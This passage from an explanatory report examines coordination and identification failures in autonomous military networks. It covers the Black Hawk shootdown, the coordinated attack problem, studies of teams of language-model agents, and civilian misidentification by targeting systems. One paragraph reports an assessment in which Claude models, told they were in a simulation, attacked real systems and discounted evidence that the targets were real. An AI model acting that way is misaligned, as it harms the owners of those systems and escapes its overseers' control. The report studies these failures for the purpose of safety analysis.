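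Sensors that all work properly can still give conflicting readings because they respond to different things. When a driver switches off a truck's engine, the ground sensors stop detecting the truck, though it is still visible to the drone. An agent that relies on the ground sensors may conclude that the road is empty.

Sensors cannot detect when two machines use the same label for different things. Three companies built the patrol's machines, and one may use "clear" for a road without obstacles while another uses it for a road without civilians. Their machines would then exchange the word without a transmission error but interpret it differently. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, make the general point that sharing information is different from sharing its meaning, since two agents can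 sort the same scene into different categories. Software that invents its own labels has the same weakness. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on nine coordination problems and traced poor coordination with other agents to arbitrary conventions.

Orders also go out of date. An agent that was out of contact when a rule changed will obey the old rule, and an agent that received the change may still fail to act on it. *STALE* (2026), a test of language-model assistants on 400 scenarios in which new facts implicitly overturn old ones, found that a model could recognise a memory as outdated without applying the new belief. Models had particular difficulty with changes that should have overturned several further conclusions. In the example unit, a command agent might correctly record that the market has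 moved to Tuesday but keep the no-fire hours set for Thursday.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same operation, which protected Kurdish refugees by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. Leveson, Allen and Storey analysed the accident with STAMP, Leveson's control-based method, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. Their analysis is useful here because it records what people at each level believed.

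The helicopters entered the zone first. Their crews checked in with an AWACS (a radar aircraft whose crew directs other aircraft) and landed at the town of Zakhu. Half an hour later they reported that they were leaving for Irbil, deep inside the zone. The F-15s entered about an hour after the helicopters to check the zone for hostile aircraft. Around then the helicopters flew in among mountains, and their signals faded from the AWACS screens. The computer kept moving their track at its last known speed and direction, but without the letter H that marked it as a helicopter.

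Two minutes later the lead F-15 pilot picked up a low, slow aircraft. It did not answer the IFF challenge with the code for the zone. A different IFF mode showed a friendly reply for one second and then none for four or five. The pilot reported the contact twice. The AWACS controllers first answered that they had nothing there, then that they had radar returns, but did not say these might be friendly. The pilot flew past to look, took the aircraft for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew, and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "tally two". After one more IFF check, both pilots fired.

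| Who | What they believed | Why | What it led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk pilots | Their IFF code was right, and they could enter before the fighters | They did not know that the zone had its own code; an official exception covered their frequent trips to Zakhu | They were in the zone early, answering with the wrong code |
| Both F-15 pilots | No friendly helicopters were in the zone | Almost everyone had told them so, and nobody had told them of the exception | They expected any helicopter to be hostile |
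| Lead F-15 pilot | The helicopters were Hinds, and the wingman agreed | Training photographs showed Black Hawks from the ground, without the extra fuel tanks these carried; "tally two" sounded like a confirmation | The lead pilot gave the order to attack |
| Wingman | "Tally two" meant only that two helicopters were in sight | This was the wingman's later testimony | The wingman never identified the target, but fired |
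| En route controller on the AWACS | The helicopters were near the edge of the zone | They usually stayed there, and the controller did not know which town the call sign "Lima" stood for | No warning that the radar returns might be friendly |
| Controller for the zone | No Black Hawks were in the zone | By habit, the en route controller kept helicopters instead of handing them over | No warning to the F-15s |
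| Senior director on the AWACS | The helicopters had landed somewhere | Their signal had disappeared | The crew left the helicopter symbol off the display |
| Airborne command officer | The pilots would ask before firing on an unidentified aircraft | The rules of engagement required it | No order to hold fire |
| Commander of the whole task force | All pilots received the helicopter schedules | The F-16 squadron's briefings included them | Nobody sent them to the F-15 squadron |

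Many of these beliefs were reasonable. The task force commander had ridden in the helicopters and flown with the F-16 squadron to see for himself, and he assumed that squadron's practice was normal. It was an exception, because its leader had made a special effort to get the schedules, knowing that F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron's leader had made no such effort because F-15s did not fly that low.

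The oldest differences concerned rules. The Black Hawks lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios, and staff had told the commander that the Black Hawks used the en route frequency for safety. The fighter pilots' instructions listed the aircraft types for which they should switch their radios to ordinary mode, and the Black Hawk was not on the list. The fighter and helicopter crews therefore could not have talked even on the same frequency. Helicopter pilots testified that six months earlier they had complained about fighters locking radar onto them and had asked for a way to communicate.

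Leveson and colleagues compare each person's beliefs with the actual situation. Comparing the beliefs with one another also shows that, by the time the F-15s fired, their pilots and nearly all of the AWACS crew agreed that no friendly helicopters were deep in the zone. The people in the helicopters knew better but had no way to talk to the F-15 pilots. Asking the rest of the AWACS crew for a second opinion might only have strengthened the mistake. The en route controller, who had at least known that the helicopters were flying, was the most likely to disagree.

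The evidence about what people believed is weaker than the table suggests. Several witnesses faced possible court martial, the pilots' explanations changed within a week, and the lead pilot had forgotten to switch on the cockpit recorder. Nobody has fully explained the brief friendly IFF reply. The official report blamed a wrong code, but an Air Force analysis found that the F-15s should have received a reply whatever code the helicopters were using.

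Blane, Rafferty and Stanton (2012), in *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems*, treated the same accident as a failure of several interacting systems. They analysed it with four methods, including STAMP, and judged Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork the best. They did not settle which methods could also predict such an accident, and the builder of a new network needs one that can.

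### Why complete agreement is out of reach

More messages would have helped over Iraq, but the coordinated attack problem shows the limit of what messages can achieve. Two divisions of an army sit on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

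General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A cannot rely on B until A knows that the message arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. But B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A will not attack without it, so B needs an acknowledgement in turn. The generals never reach a point at which both can safely stop exchanging messages.

Halpern and Moses give a short proof that no number of delivered messages is enough for the generals to attack together. With no messages delivered, B knows nothing of the plan, so they cannot attack together. Suppose that k delivered messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. Since the generals only attack together, the receiver would have to attack without it too. Then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts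 the assumption.

The generals lack common knowledge. Eφ means "everyone knows φ", E²φ means "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. A fact φ is common knowledge when Eᵏφ holds for every k. Each message that gets through adds at most one level, and a guaranteed joint attack requires every level. The general theorem is that when messages may fail to arrive, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have become so without any messages. Therefore, the only protocol that never lets a general attack alone is one in which nobody ever attacks. This is true even if the second general only has to attack eventually, rather than at the same time as the first.

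Even reliable delivery cannot give agents common knowledge if its timing is uncertain. Suppose a message always arrives, either at once or after a delay of ε seconds. The sender must wait ε seconds to be sure that the receiver has it. Each further level of "I know that you know that I know" takes another ε seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the agents would never reach it.

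Real networks coordinate all the same, because most tasks need less than common knowledge. If a group can put a probability on losing a message, it can aim to agree with high probability. In the farm-building case, if each copy of the cancellation has one chance in 50 of getting lost, sending three copies reduces the chance of losing all of them to

(1/50)³ = 1/125,000,

but only if the losses are independent. A ridge or a jammer that stops one copy will probably stop all three. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that in the situations for which this problem is a model, the probability of loss is often hard to characterise at all.

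Halpern and Moses also define weaker forms of agreement. If every broadcast is guaranteed to reach everyone within a known interval, members can count on acting within that interval of each other. If delivery is guaranteed but has no time limit, they can count only on everyone eventually learning what was broadcast. If their clocks are close enough, they can agree on what holds at a given clock time, which suits systems that work in phases.

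Clocks also offer a way round the cancellation problem, because time passes for every member without any message. Suppose each approval lapses after 30 seconds unless the commander renews it, and the battery checks the expiry time itself. To cancel, the commander simply stops renewing. If a renewal gets lost, the strike stops, which may let a guerrilla escape but does not shell a farmyard. With invented figures of two seconds' difference between clocks and 25 seconds for a shell's flight, the last shell lands at most

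30 + 2 + 25 = 57 seconds

after the last renewal. The commander need not know whether any message arrived. The theorem rules out certainty that two agents will act together. It leaves room for near-certainty that one of them will refrain, provided that doing nothing is the safe choice. That condition holds for a shell not yet fired, and it may fail for a drone that must climb to avoid a helicopter.

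### The common operational picture

Armed forces usually try to prevent divergence with a common operational picture, a shared map of positions, identities and tasks that every member uses. A perfect one would eliminate divergence. Halpern and Moses note that when several processors share one memory and draw all their knowledge from it, whatever any of them knows is common knowledge. A network spread over a valley has no shared memory, so it sends out copies of the picture, which age at different rates and may get lost.

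Even so, a central picture is worth having. The Patriot battery in 2003 suffered from too little shared information. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that plan physical tasks as a team, found that messages between the agents only partly made up for the loss of a central view of the whole team's state.

Such a picture can mislead everyone at once, as it did in the Black Hawk case. A data link sent the AWACS display to commanders on the ground in real time. According to the senior director's court-martial testimony, the crew removed the helicopter symbol partly because they did not know where the helicopter was and did not want to send out a false position. This made a lost friendly helicopter look the same on the map as no helicopter. A symbol meaning "friendly, last seen here, position now unknown" would have been more accurate than a guess or a blank.

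Copying also removes the disagreements that might expose a mistake. Suppose two agents with separate cameras each confuse civilian and military vehicles one time in 20, independently. They will disagree about 9.5 per cent of vehicles (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), and each disagreement is a reason to look again. Both will be wrong about the same vehicle only once in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). If the second agent copies the first agent's label from the shared picture, they never disagree, and both are wrong once in 20, twenty times as often. If the same dust obscured both cameras, the rates would fall between these figures.

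An experiment in *S-Bus* (2026) offers weak support for the same point. Four language-model agents worked on software problems through one shared record. When all four kept reading the latest version, 40.6 per cent of runs ended in corrupted work, against 29.1 per cent when one agent stopped reading updates partway. The up-to-date agents all proposed redundant fixes for the same step. The experiment shows that agents with identical information can make the same mistake together. It gives no reason to keep soldiers or machines uninformed, because the paper attributes the difference to the unusual arrangement in which every agent wrote to a single record.

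Agents that share a picture may also interpret its labels differently, and somebody must decide what to put on it. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal* about an army project to combine swarms with mixed teams of people and machines, supports sharing knowledge among team members but warns that no operation can use every data point, that omitting some may misrepresent the situation, and that checking safety-critical information takes time. In the truck example, each second of checking adds 15 metres to the error. A better design for the example unit would probably share reports widely, each with its source and time, and have the armed drone judge what it is about to hit from its own images before it sees anyone else's label.

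### Language-model agents in teams

Teams of software agents built on language models have produced many recorded coordination failures. Few of these agents control anything physical, but like the two command agents, they exchange messages, hold partial information and act on beliefs about one another.

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published an early study of seven popular frameworks for such teams, covering more than 200 tasks. According to the review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), they sorted the failures into 14 kinds, and one breakdown puts about 37 per cent under misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or missing context. *Position* (2026), a paper on teams whose members read and change shared data, cites failure rates of 41 to 86.7 per cent. It argues that many of these failures are what database engineers call stale reads and lost updates, and that slow model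 responses make them worse, because the data can change while an agent is still reasoning. The truck problem arises in the same way, except that the delay there is in transmission.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but touched overlapping code. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features. Letting the agents send messages reduced clashes between their edits but did not significantly raise their success rate. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would change but never discussed what values the code should use.

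The researchers read 50 of the failures closely. In 42 per cent of them, one agent had clearly stated what it was doing and the other acted as if it had not. The receiver got the message but did not update its picture of the situation, so an acknowledgement of receipt would not have revealed the problem. Success on 46 tasks fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 30.0 per cent with four. *CoCoBench* found a smaller decline, from 48.8 to 43.1 per cent, and the strongest models it tested stayed fairly stable.

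Later work shows that the gap can close. *Relic* (2026) tested a different way of organising pairs of equals on the same benchmark. On 47 tasks with the same model throughout, a single agent completed 26, an ordinary pair 13 and a Relic pair 28. Poor coordination is therefore not a fixed property of the models, and the January figures are weak evidence of what a well-organised team can do now.

*Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) uses a bomb-defusal game to separate agents' ability to solve a problem from their ability to communicate about it. One agent sees the bomb but cannot hear, another holds the manual but can only gesture, and the third can cut wires but cannot see. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90 per cent of the puzzles when one agent had all the information, but 41 per cent as a team of three. Across seven models, team success ranged from 20 to 86 per cent.

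Li and colleagues then looked for false beliefs about teammates in the 771 lost games. In 74 per cent, an agent acted on a guess about what a teammate's signal meant, as the lead F-15 pilot did with "tally two". In 28 per cent, an agent chose an answer that fitted the bomb's state when the answer was sent, although the bomb would have changed by the time of the cut. These shares are approximate because language models did most of the sorting, and people reviewed only the cases on which the models disagreed. The study also left out the most capable models.

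Agents can also defer to each other too readily. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) studied 400 conversations between pairs of agents that each held part of a puzzle. It found that the agents complied too much, whereas people tend to be stuck in their own point of view. When an agent gives way too readily, a useful disagreement becomes a shared error. The study used GPT-4o, which was already old by then, so newer agents may behave differently.

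*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the mechanisms in this section. The researchers ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on web, office and programming tasks, and deliberately lost, delayed, truncated or corrupted messages, or replaced them with old ones. Of the 15,882 runs in which such a fault took effect, 80.2 per cent ended in failure. Among the failures with complete records, about a fifth were silent, meaning that the team carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. No failures were silent when the final hand-over of evidence went missing or came too late, but 76.2 per cent were silent when a message arrived with part of its content missing. For the example unit, this suggests that an approval that never arrives is less dangerous than one that arrives without its condition "only if the road is empty".

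The arrangement of the team mattered more than the choice of model. Teams with a single route for information succeeded in about 3 per cent of the faulted runs, compared with 53 per cent for teams in which the worker's evidence also went directly to the agent that made the final decision. In a matched comparison, changing the arrangement turned between 19.3 and 27.0 per cent of failed runs into successes, while changing the model did so for at most 4.5 per cent. The extra route helped only when the fault did not affect it. In the example unit, every image reaches the strike agent through the search agent, so a direct link from the scouts to the strike agent would be a simple way to add a second route.

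A correct picture of the situation is of limited use to an agent that discounts it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In four incidents, testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to real systems, which the models then attacked. Anthropic had at first attributed the attacks to the models' belief that everything was simulated, but the assessment found that the models had reasoned in a biased way about evidence to the contrary and had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, one model, Claude Mythos 5, kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Each incident involved a single model instance, so none was a failure of coordination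 between agents.

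## Telling guerrillas from civilians

Even if every member of the example unit shared one up-to-date picture, that picture could still show a farmer as a guerrilla. Accurate shells, synchronised clocks and approvals that expire do little to protect the farmer, because the weapon is meant to hit whoever is labelled a guerrilla. Identification is therefore the central safety function of an anti-guerrilla network. A Patriot crew can at least challenge an aircraft's transponder, but guerrillas wear no reliable mark, and a civilian filmed from 3,000 metres doesn't know that anyone is watching.

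### The legal rule and the presumption in doubt

The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters at all times and to direct attacks only at military targets. Civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but the treaties don't define taking a direct part. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) proposes that an act counts only if it is likely to harm one side's military operations or protected people or objects, if the harm follows directly from the act, and if the act's purpose is to help one side against another. Preparing for the act, travelling to it and returning from it count as part of it.

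Suppose a farmer in the valley helps to fire a mortar one night. On the ICRC's reading, the unit may attack him on his way to the mortar, while he helps to fire it and on his way home, but not while he hoes his field the next morning. If he has a continuing role as a fighter in an organised group, however, he is no longer a civilian, and the unit may attack him in the field too, until he gives up that role. Even a perfect camera would show the same man hoeing in both cases. An image also cannot show the purpose of an act, since a man with a rifle may be guarding sheep.

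An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* traces this rule to Article 50 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I, and the ICRC applies the same presumption to internal conflicts. An autonomous system must therefore label an unidentified person "civilian" by default and fire only if it has positive evidence to the contrary. The ICRC's recommendations don't give a percentage for how much doubt rules out an attack, so somebody has to choose a threshold.

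The ICRC's guidance isn't binding, and states interpret the law differently. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the guidance with the US Department of Defense's approach. A network that combines forces from several countries could therefore contain two command agents that apply different tests to the same farmer.

Lawyers judge an attack by what the attackers knew and did. An accident is any unintended harm, so it can result from either a lawful or an unlawful attack, as these invented cases show.

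| What happens | Legal view | Engineering view |
|---|---|---|
| The commander shells a mortar team, expecting that a shepherd nearby may die | Lawful if the commander took feasible precautions and the expected harm was not excessive for the military gain | Not an accident, because the commander foresaw the death and accepted it |
| Good evidence indicates six fighters, but they are well-diggers | Possibly lawful, given what the commander could have known | Accident |
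| Nobody can tell who the six are, and the commander fires anyway | Unlawful | Not an accident, though the design let the order through |
| A software update changes the label for unidentified people to "hostile", and nobody notices | Depends on what checks those responsible made | Accident |

If a force accepts more civilian deaths in advance, it could reduce its accident rate without saving anyone, because those deaths would not be counted as accidents.

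A real strike resembles the second case. On 1 April 2018 an American drone attack in Somalia killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. They had taken a lift in a pickup truck. A task force watching live video had logged every "adult male" who got in or out, and it mistook the woman and child for a man. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that the inquiry found the task force had followed standard procedures, from which an engineer would conclude that the procedures were inadequate.

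### Why a good classifier is mostly wrong

Suppose the example unit takes over a wider district with 20,000 adults, of whom 100 are guerrillas. Its classifier, the software that sorts people into categories, flags 95 per cent of guerrillas (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags

0.95 × 100 = 95 guerrillas and 0.01 × 19,900 = 199 civilians.

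Only 95 of the 294 people flagged (about 32 per cent) are guerrillas. Yet the maker could truthfully call the product 99 per cent accurate, because it sorts 19,796 of the 20,000 adults correctly. The share is low because guerrillas are rare, as enemy missiles were for the Patriots. On a test range where half the figures are fighters, 99 per cent of those flagged by the same software would be fighters, so a good result there is weak evidence of how reliable its flags would be in a village.

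The unit could require a second classifier with the same error rates to agree before it acts. This helps less if the two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

| Second classifier | Guerrillas flagged by both | Civilians flagged by both | Guerrillas among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently of the first | 90 | 2 | 98% |
| Repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 22 | 81% |
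| Repeats half of them | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Copies the first | 95 | 199 | 32% |

Requiring a second, independent check to agree before flagging anyone nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also means missing about ten guerrillas instead of five. If the two checks share even a tenth of their false alarms, about eleven times as many civilians are flagged by both as when the checks are independent.

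### Repeated reports mistaken for confirmation

Software that combines reports often uses odds. Before any report, the odds that a given adult is a guerrilla are 1 to 199. A flag is 95 times as likely for a guerrilla as for a civilian (0.95 ÷ 0.01), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 95.

Now suppose Scout 1 flags a man at a well. The search agent enters the flag in the picture, and the strike agent's copy repeats it. The armed drone receives the label with its orders and sends it back attached to its own images. If the software treats these as three independent reports, it calculates odds of

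95³ ÷ 199 ≈ 4,300 to 1,

or 99.98 per cent. The correct figure is still 32 per cent, because only one camera has made a judgement. Every message was an accurate report of what its sender held, so a check for transmission errors would find nothing.

Designers can prevent this by attaching an identifier to each original observation and counting each one only once. Less obvious links between observations are harder to remove. Two scouts may film the same bundle of poles from the same side, or two companies may have trained their classifiers on the same photographs. Phone data has a similar weakness. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) investigates an Israeli intelligence system that rates how likely people in Gaza are to be militants. One officer told the magazine that if a marked man had given his phone to a son or brother, the army would bomb that person at home. The phone's history would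 incriminate the wrong man, and the same phone's location would seem to confirm where he was.

The best-documented recent example comes from a war between states. On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people by UN and Iranian counts, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). American records still listed the building as a naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff then reviewed the building several times without updating that database, and repeated reviews add little evidence when they all start from the same old record.

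Armies are now building networks in which such links are normal. The head of an Israeli military data unit said in Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, "Today everyone is holding the same system with the same data."

### What is known about real systems

The most specific public error rate for a system that marks people comes from the Lavender investigation, which relies on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had flagged and found that about 90 per cent had links to Hamas. According to the officers, the army then approved sweeping use of the results. At its peak, Lavender flagged 37,000 people. If the 90 per cent held for all of them, about 3,700 had no such link.

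The 90 per cent figure is the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged, so it is comparable to, and far better than, the 32 per cent in the example district. But it applies only to the setting that staff tested. One officer said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran short. In the example district, a looser setting that caught 99 guerrillas but flagged 3 per cent of civilians would cut the share of guerrillas among those flagged from 32 to 14 per cent. Staff also checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than the legal test. According to another source, the training data for "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. Officers described a check of about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male, which could not catch a wrongly flagged man.

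The Israeli military rejects this account. In a description it updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that no one becomes a target just by being in it. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, a second officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on the strike. The IDF also says that such tools reduce errors, but its description gives no error rate.

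The dispute resumed in autumn 2026 over "NAZA", a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers. As Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026) recounts, the IDF replied that the witnesses mostly knew only the early stages of targeting and that it had reviewed hundreds of incidents. The Guardian, which produced the film, answered that some of the witnesses had taken part in final authorisation. The IDF describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what people did under pressure, so both accounts could be accurate. The IDF could help settle the dispute by releasing the results of its reviews.

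The evidence on American systems is about objects more than people. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses software to detect people and vehicles in drone video and other images. Military Times reports that the software identifies objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time. That figure dates from 2024 or earlier, so it may understate the software's current accuracy. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack, which killed two farm workers and maimed a third. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle but did not establish who was inside.

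Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017, using records from the monitoring group Airwars. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the figures. Airwars counted 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths tripled, but deaths per strike rose only by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Washington loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia at about the same time, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the comparison can't show that Maven increased harm, though it doesn't support the claim that Maven reduced it.

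Any such error rate also depends on who counts the dead. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there killed 91 to 167 civilians, while US forces had confirmed five civilian deaths. The Intercept (2019) reported that after the 2018 pickup strike, US Africa Command announced it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and took a year to admit the two civilian deaths.

AFRICOM's standard of proof helps to explain the gap. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* describes a review of strikes in November 2025 that residents said had killed 10 to 12 civilians. AFRICOM confirmed that it had bombed the area, but did not find it more likely than not that its strikes had caused the deaths. The law presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt before a strike, but a death is not counted as an error if the evidence afterwards is doubtful,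 so the official error rate will tend to be too low.

Africa Command stopped sharing casualty assessments in spring 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026), so outsiders now have less to check. In some cases, nobody admits to the strike. Anews' *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians* (2026), which relays a Guardian investigation, reports that a strike on 10 November 2026 killed two men who, a relative said, were gathering frankincense. Local officials said that the United States and the United Arab Emirates share targeting information. Africa Command denied carrying out the strike, and the Emirates did not answer questions. When one state supplies the information and another carries out the strike, neither might record a mistake as its own.

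### How opponents adapt

Guerrillas can defeat a classifier without understanding it if they notice what their comrades were doing before the shells arrived and stop doing it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His targets belong to a regular army, which has to hide vehicles and artillery, whereas a guerrilla can hide a rifle under a coat.

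Guerrillas can also make themselves look like civilians, while war makes civilians look more like guerrillas. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit, which +972 quotes, lists frequent changes of phone and address among the signs that could raise a person's rating. Families who flee bombing change both. Suppose the guerrillas in the example district change their habits and the classifier's sensitivity falls from 95 to 50 per cent. The share of guerrillas among those flagged drops from 32 to 20 per cent. If displacement then triples the false-positive rate to 3 per cent, it drops to

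50 ÷ (50 + 597) ≈ 8 per cent,

although nobody has changed a line of the software.

Deception can also create false alarms. Guerrillas might prop pipes on a frame to look like a mortar and draw fire away from the real one. They might leave a fighter's phone in a civilian house, because a strike that kills a family can win them recruits. Waiting for a second sensor to confirm the target helps little if the decoy fools both sensors.

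Retraining on recent data helps only if the data is labeled correctly. For a year after the 2018 strike, official statements counted Luul and Mariam among the "terrorists". If engineers had used that record for training, the software would have been trained to classify a woman and child in a pickup as fighters. Each such error makes similar errors more likely, yet a test against the same records would show the software improving.

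### Whether machines could do better than soldiers

A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to judge an approaching car, and may be killed by waiting longer. Fear, exhaustion and grief all make soldiers more likely to fire. An unmanned vehicle can wait longer because losing it costs only money, and it can apply the same threshold for firing on the day after an ambush as on the day before. One of the Israeli officers who spoke to +972 trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

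People also miss things that software might notice. Trained staff misread the video of the pickup, and people failed to correct the record at Minab. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab error, since satellite images showed new walls and an internet search would have revealed the school. This supports using software to look for signs of civilians in targets that people have already chosen. A false alarm from such a check usually delays a strike or lets a guerrilla escape, whereas a false alarm from software that chooses the targets can kill a civilian.

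The same Israeli officer said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made killing easier. Easier identification can also lead to more attacks, so a machine that makes fewer mistakes per decision may still kill more civilians per year. Strikes in Somalia rose from 64 to 153 between the two periods, and deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep total deaths level.

A fair test would run the software silently beside patrols and checkpoints and record how it classifies each person before the soldiers act. The soldiers would have to be on real duty, because volunteers in a laboratory aren't frightened. Investigators who knew neither the software's classification nor the soldiers' judgement would then establish who each person was, through searches, arrests and interviews. If soldiers wrongly flag 1 per cent of civilians and the software 0.5 per cent, a conventional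 trial would need about 4,700 civilians in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The investigators would also have to follow up a random sample of people whom neither had flagged, to find guerrillas that both missed.

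## What the human commander can and cannot do

### Where the system ends

If the search agent labels a farmer as a guerrilla, the commander is the last person who can stop the strike. Whether anyone has to assess how reliably the commander does this depends on where engineers draw the system boundary. If they leave the commander outside it, as "the operator", the search agent's maker only has to show that its software sends clear images and waits for an answer, and a wrong approval counts as someone else's mistake. If they include the commander, the designers have to show that a tired person looking at dark images at night will refuse the wrong targets reliably enough.

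In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* (2009), Alexander, Herbert and Kelly distinguished seven roles that people play around autonomous machines, and argued that an analyst who ignores any of them will miss some of the risk.

| Role | What the person does | Who does it in the example unit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | Stands by and steps in when something goes wrong | The commander, by refusing a target or stopping an attack |
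| Supplier of missing abilities | Does what the machines can't | The commander, by judging whether a long object is a rifle or a pole |
| General intelligence | Interprets procedures and copes with the unforeseen | The commander, by recognising a funeral procession at night |
| Mediator | Explains the machines to other people, and other people to the machines | The commander, who answers to headquarters and warns neighbouring units |
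| Maintainer | Services and repairs the machines | Technicians from the squadron, the brigade and the three companies |
| Peer | Works near the machines and has to predict them | Soldiers from other units who pass through the valley |
| Rescuer | Retrieves a machine that has crashed or got stuck | Soldiers whom the commander asks for |

The commander holds four of these roles at once and must divide attention among them. When the minibus stopped at the culvert at 20:51, the commander might have been on the radio to headquarters about something else. Roles that engineers tend to forget can also be deadly. Alexander and colleagues mention a British Army officer who was killed in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a downed drone.

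Safety engineers often treat an operator as a machine that follows procedures with some variation. Alexander and colleagues reject this because following a procedure in the real world takes much interpretation. They add that researchers often don't know what people contribute until somebody removes it. In one study, air traffic controllers managed well for a short time without the paper strips they used to keep track of flights, but qualitative research found that controllers also relied on the strips in ways the study had not addressed.

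Alexander and colleagues also argued that no machine could supply general intelligence. That was true in 2009, but language models now handle many tasks that nobody specially configured them for. The commander's remaining advantage may be knowing things that never reach the network, such as which family is holding a funeral tonight.

Alexander and colleagues propose analysing the machine, its controls and one responsible operator together as a "combined autonomous system", working through the scenarios it is likely to meet. From the outside, this combination behaves like a crewed vehicle, so it can have the same top-level safety requirements. It also suits armies and courts, which expect a particular person to be in charge, but the researchers warn that a single responsible operator easily becomes the only person blamed.

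In the example unit, the commander would form one combined system with the armed drone, another with the ground vehicle and a third with the battery. If each analysis assumed that its machine would get 40 per cent of the commander's attention, each could look sound, though the three machines together would need 120 per cent. Alexander and colleagues preferred a model of the whole system, in which every person and machine has its own responsibilities and limits, but they admitted that few engineers knew how to build such a model.

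### Whether the commander will catch the machine's errors

Alexander and colleagues warn against answering every hazard with the assurance that the operator will prevent it. To stop a wrong strike, the commander has to notice the error, understand it, have the authority to overrule the machine, be willing to do so, and have enough time. If each condition holds nine times in ten when the ones before it hold, the commander catches

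0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or 59 per cent of the errors. To catch 99 per cent, each condition would have to hold about 99.8 per cent of the time.

Operators of nuclear and chemical plants struggle to stay alert through long quiet periods, then suddenly have to step in without the understanding or practice they need. Alexander and colleagues call this the control-room problem and expect it to affect people who supervise drones. Pilots and air traffic controllers suffer less from it because their work keeps them busy.

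In the 1940s, the problems of wartime radar operators prompted the psychologist Norman Mackworth to measure the loss of alertness. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 16 per cent of these jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second.

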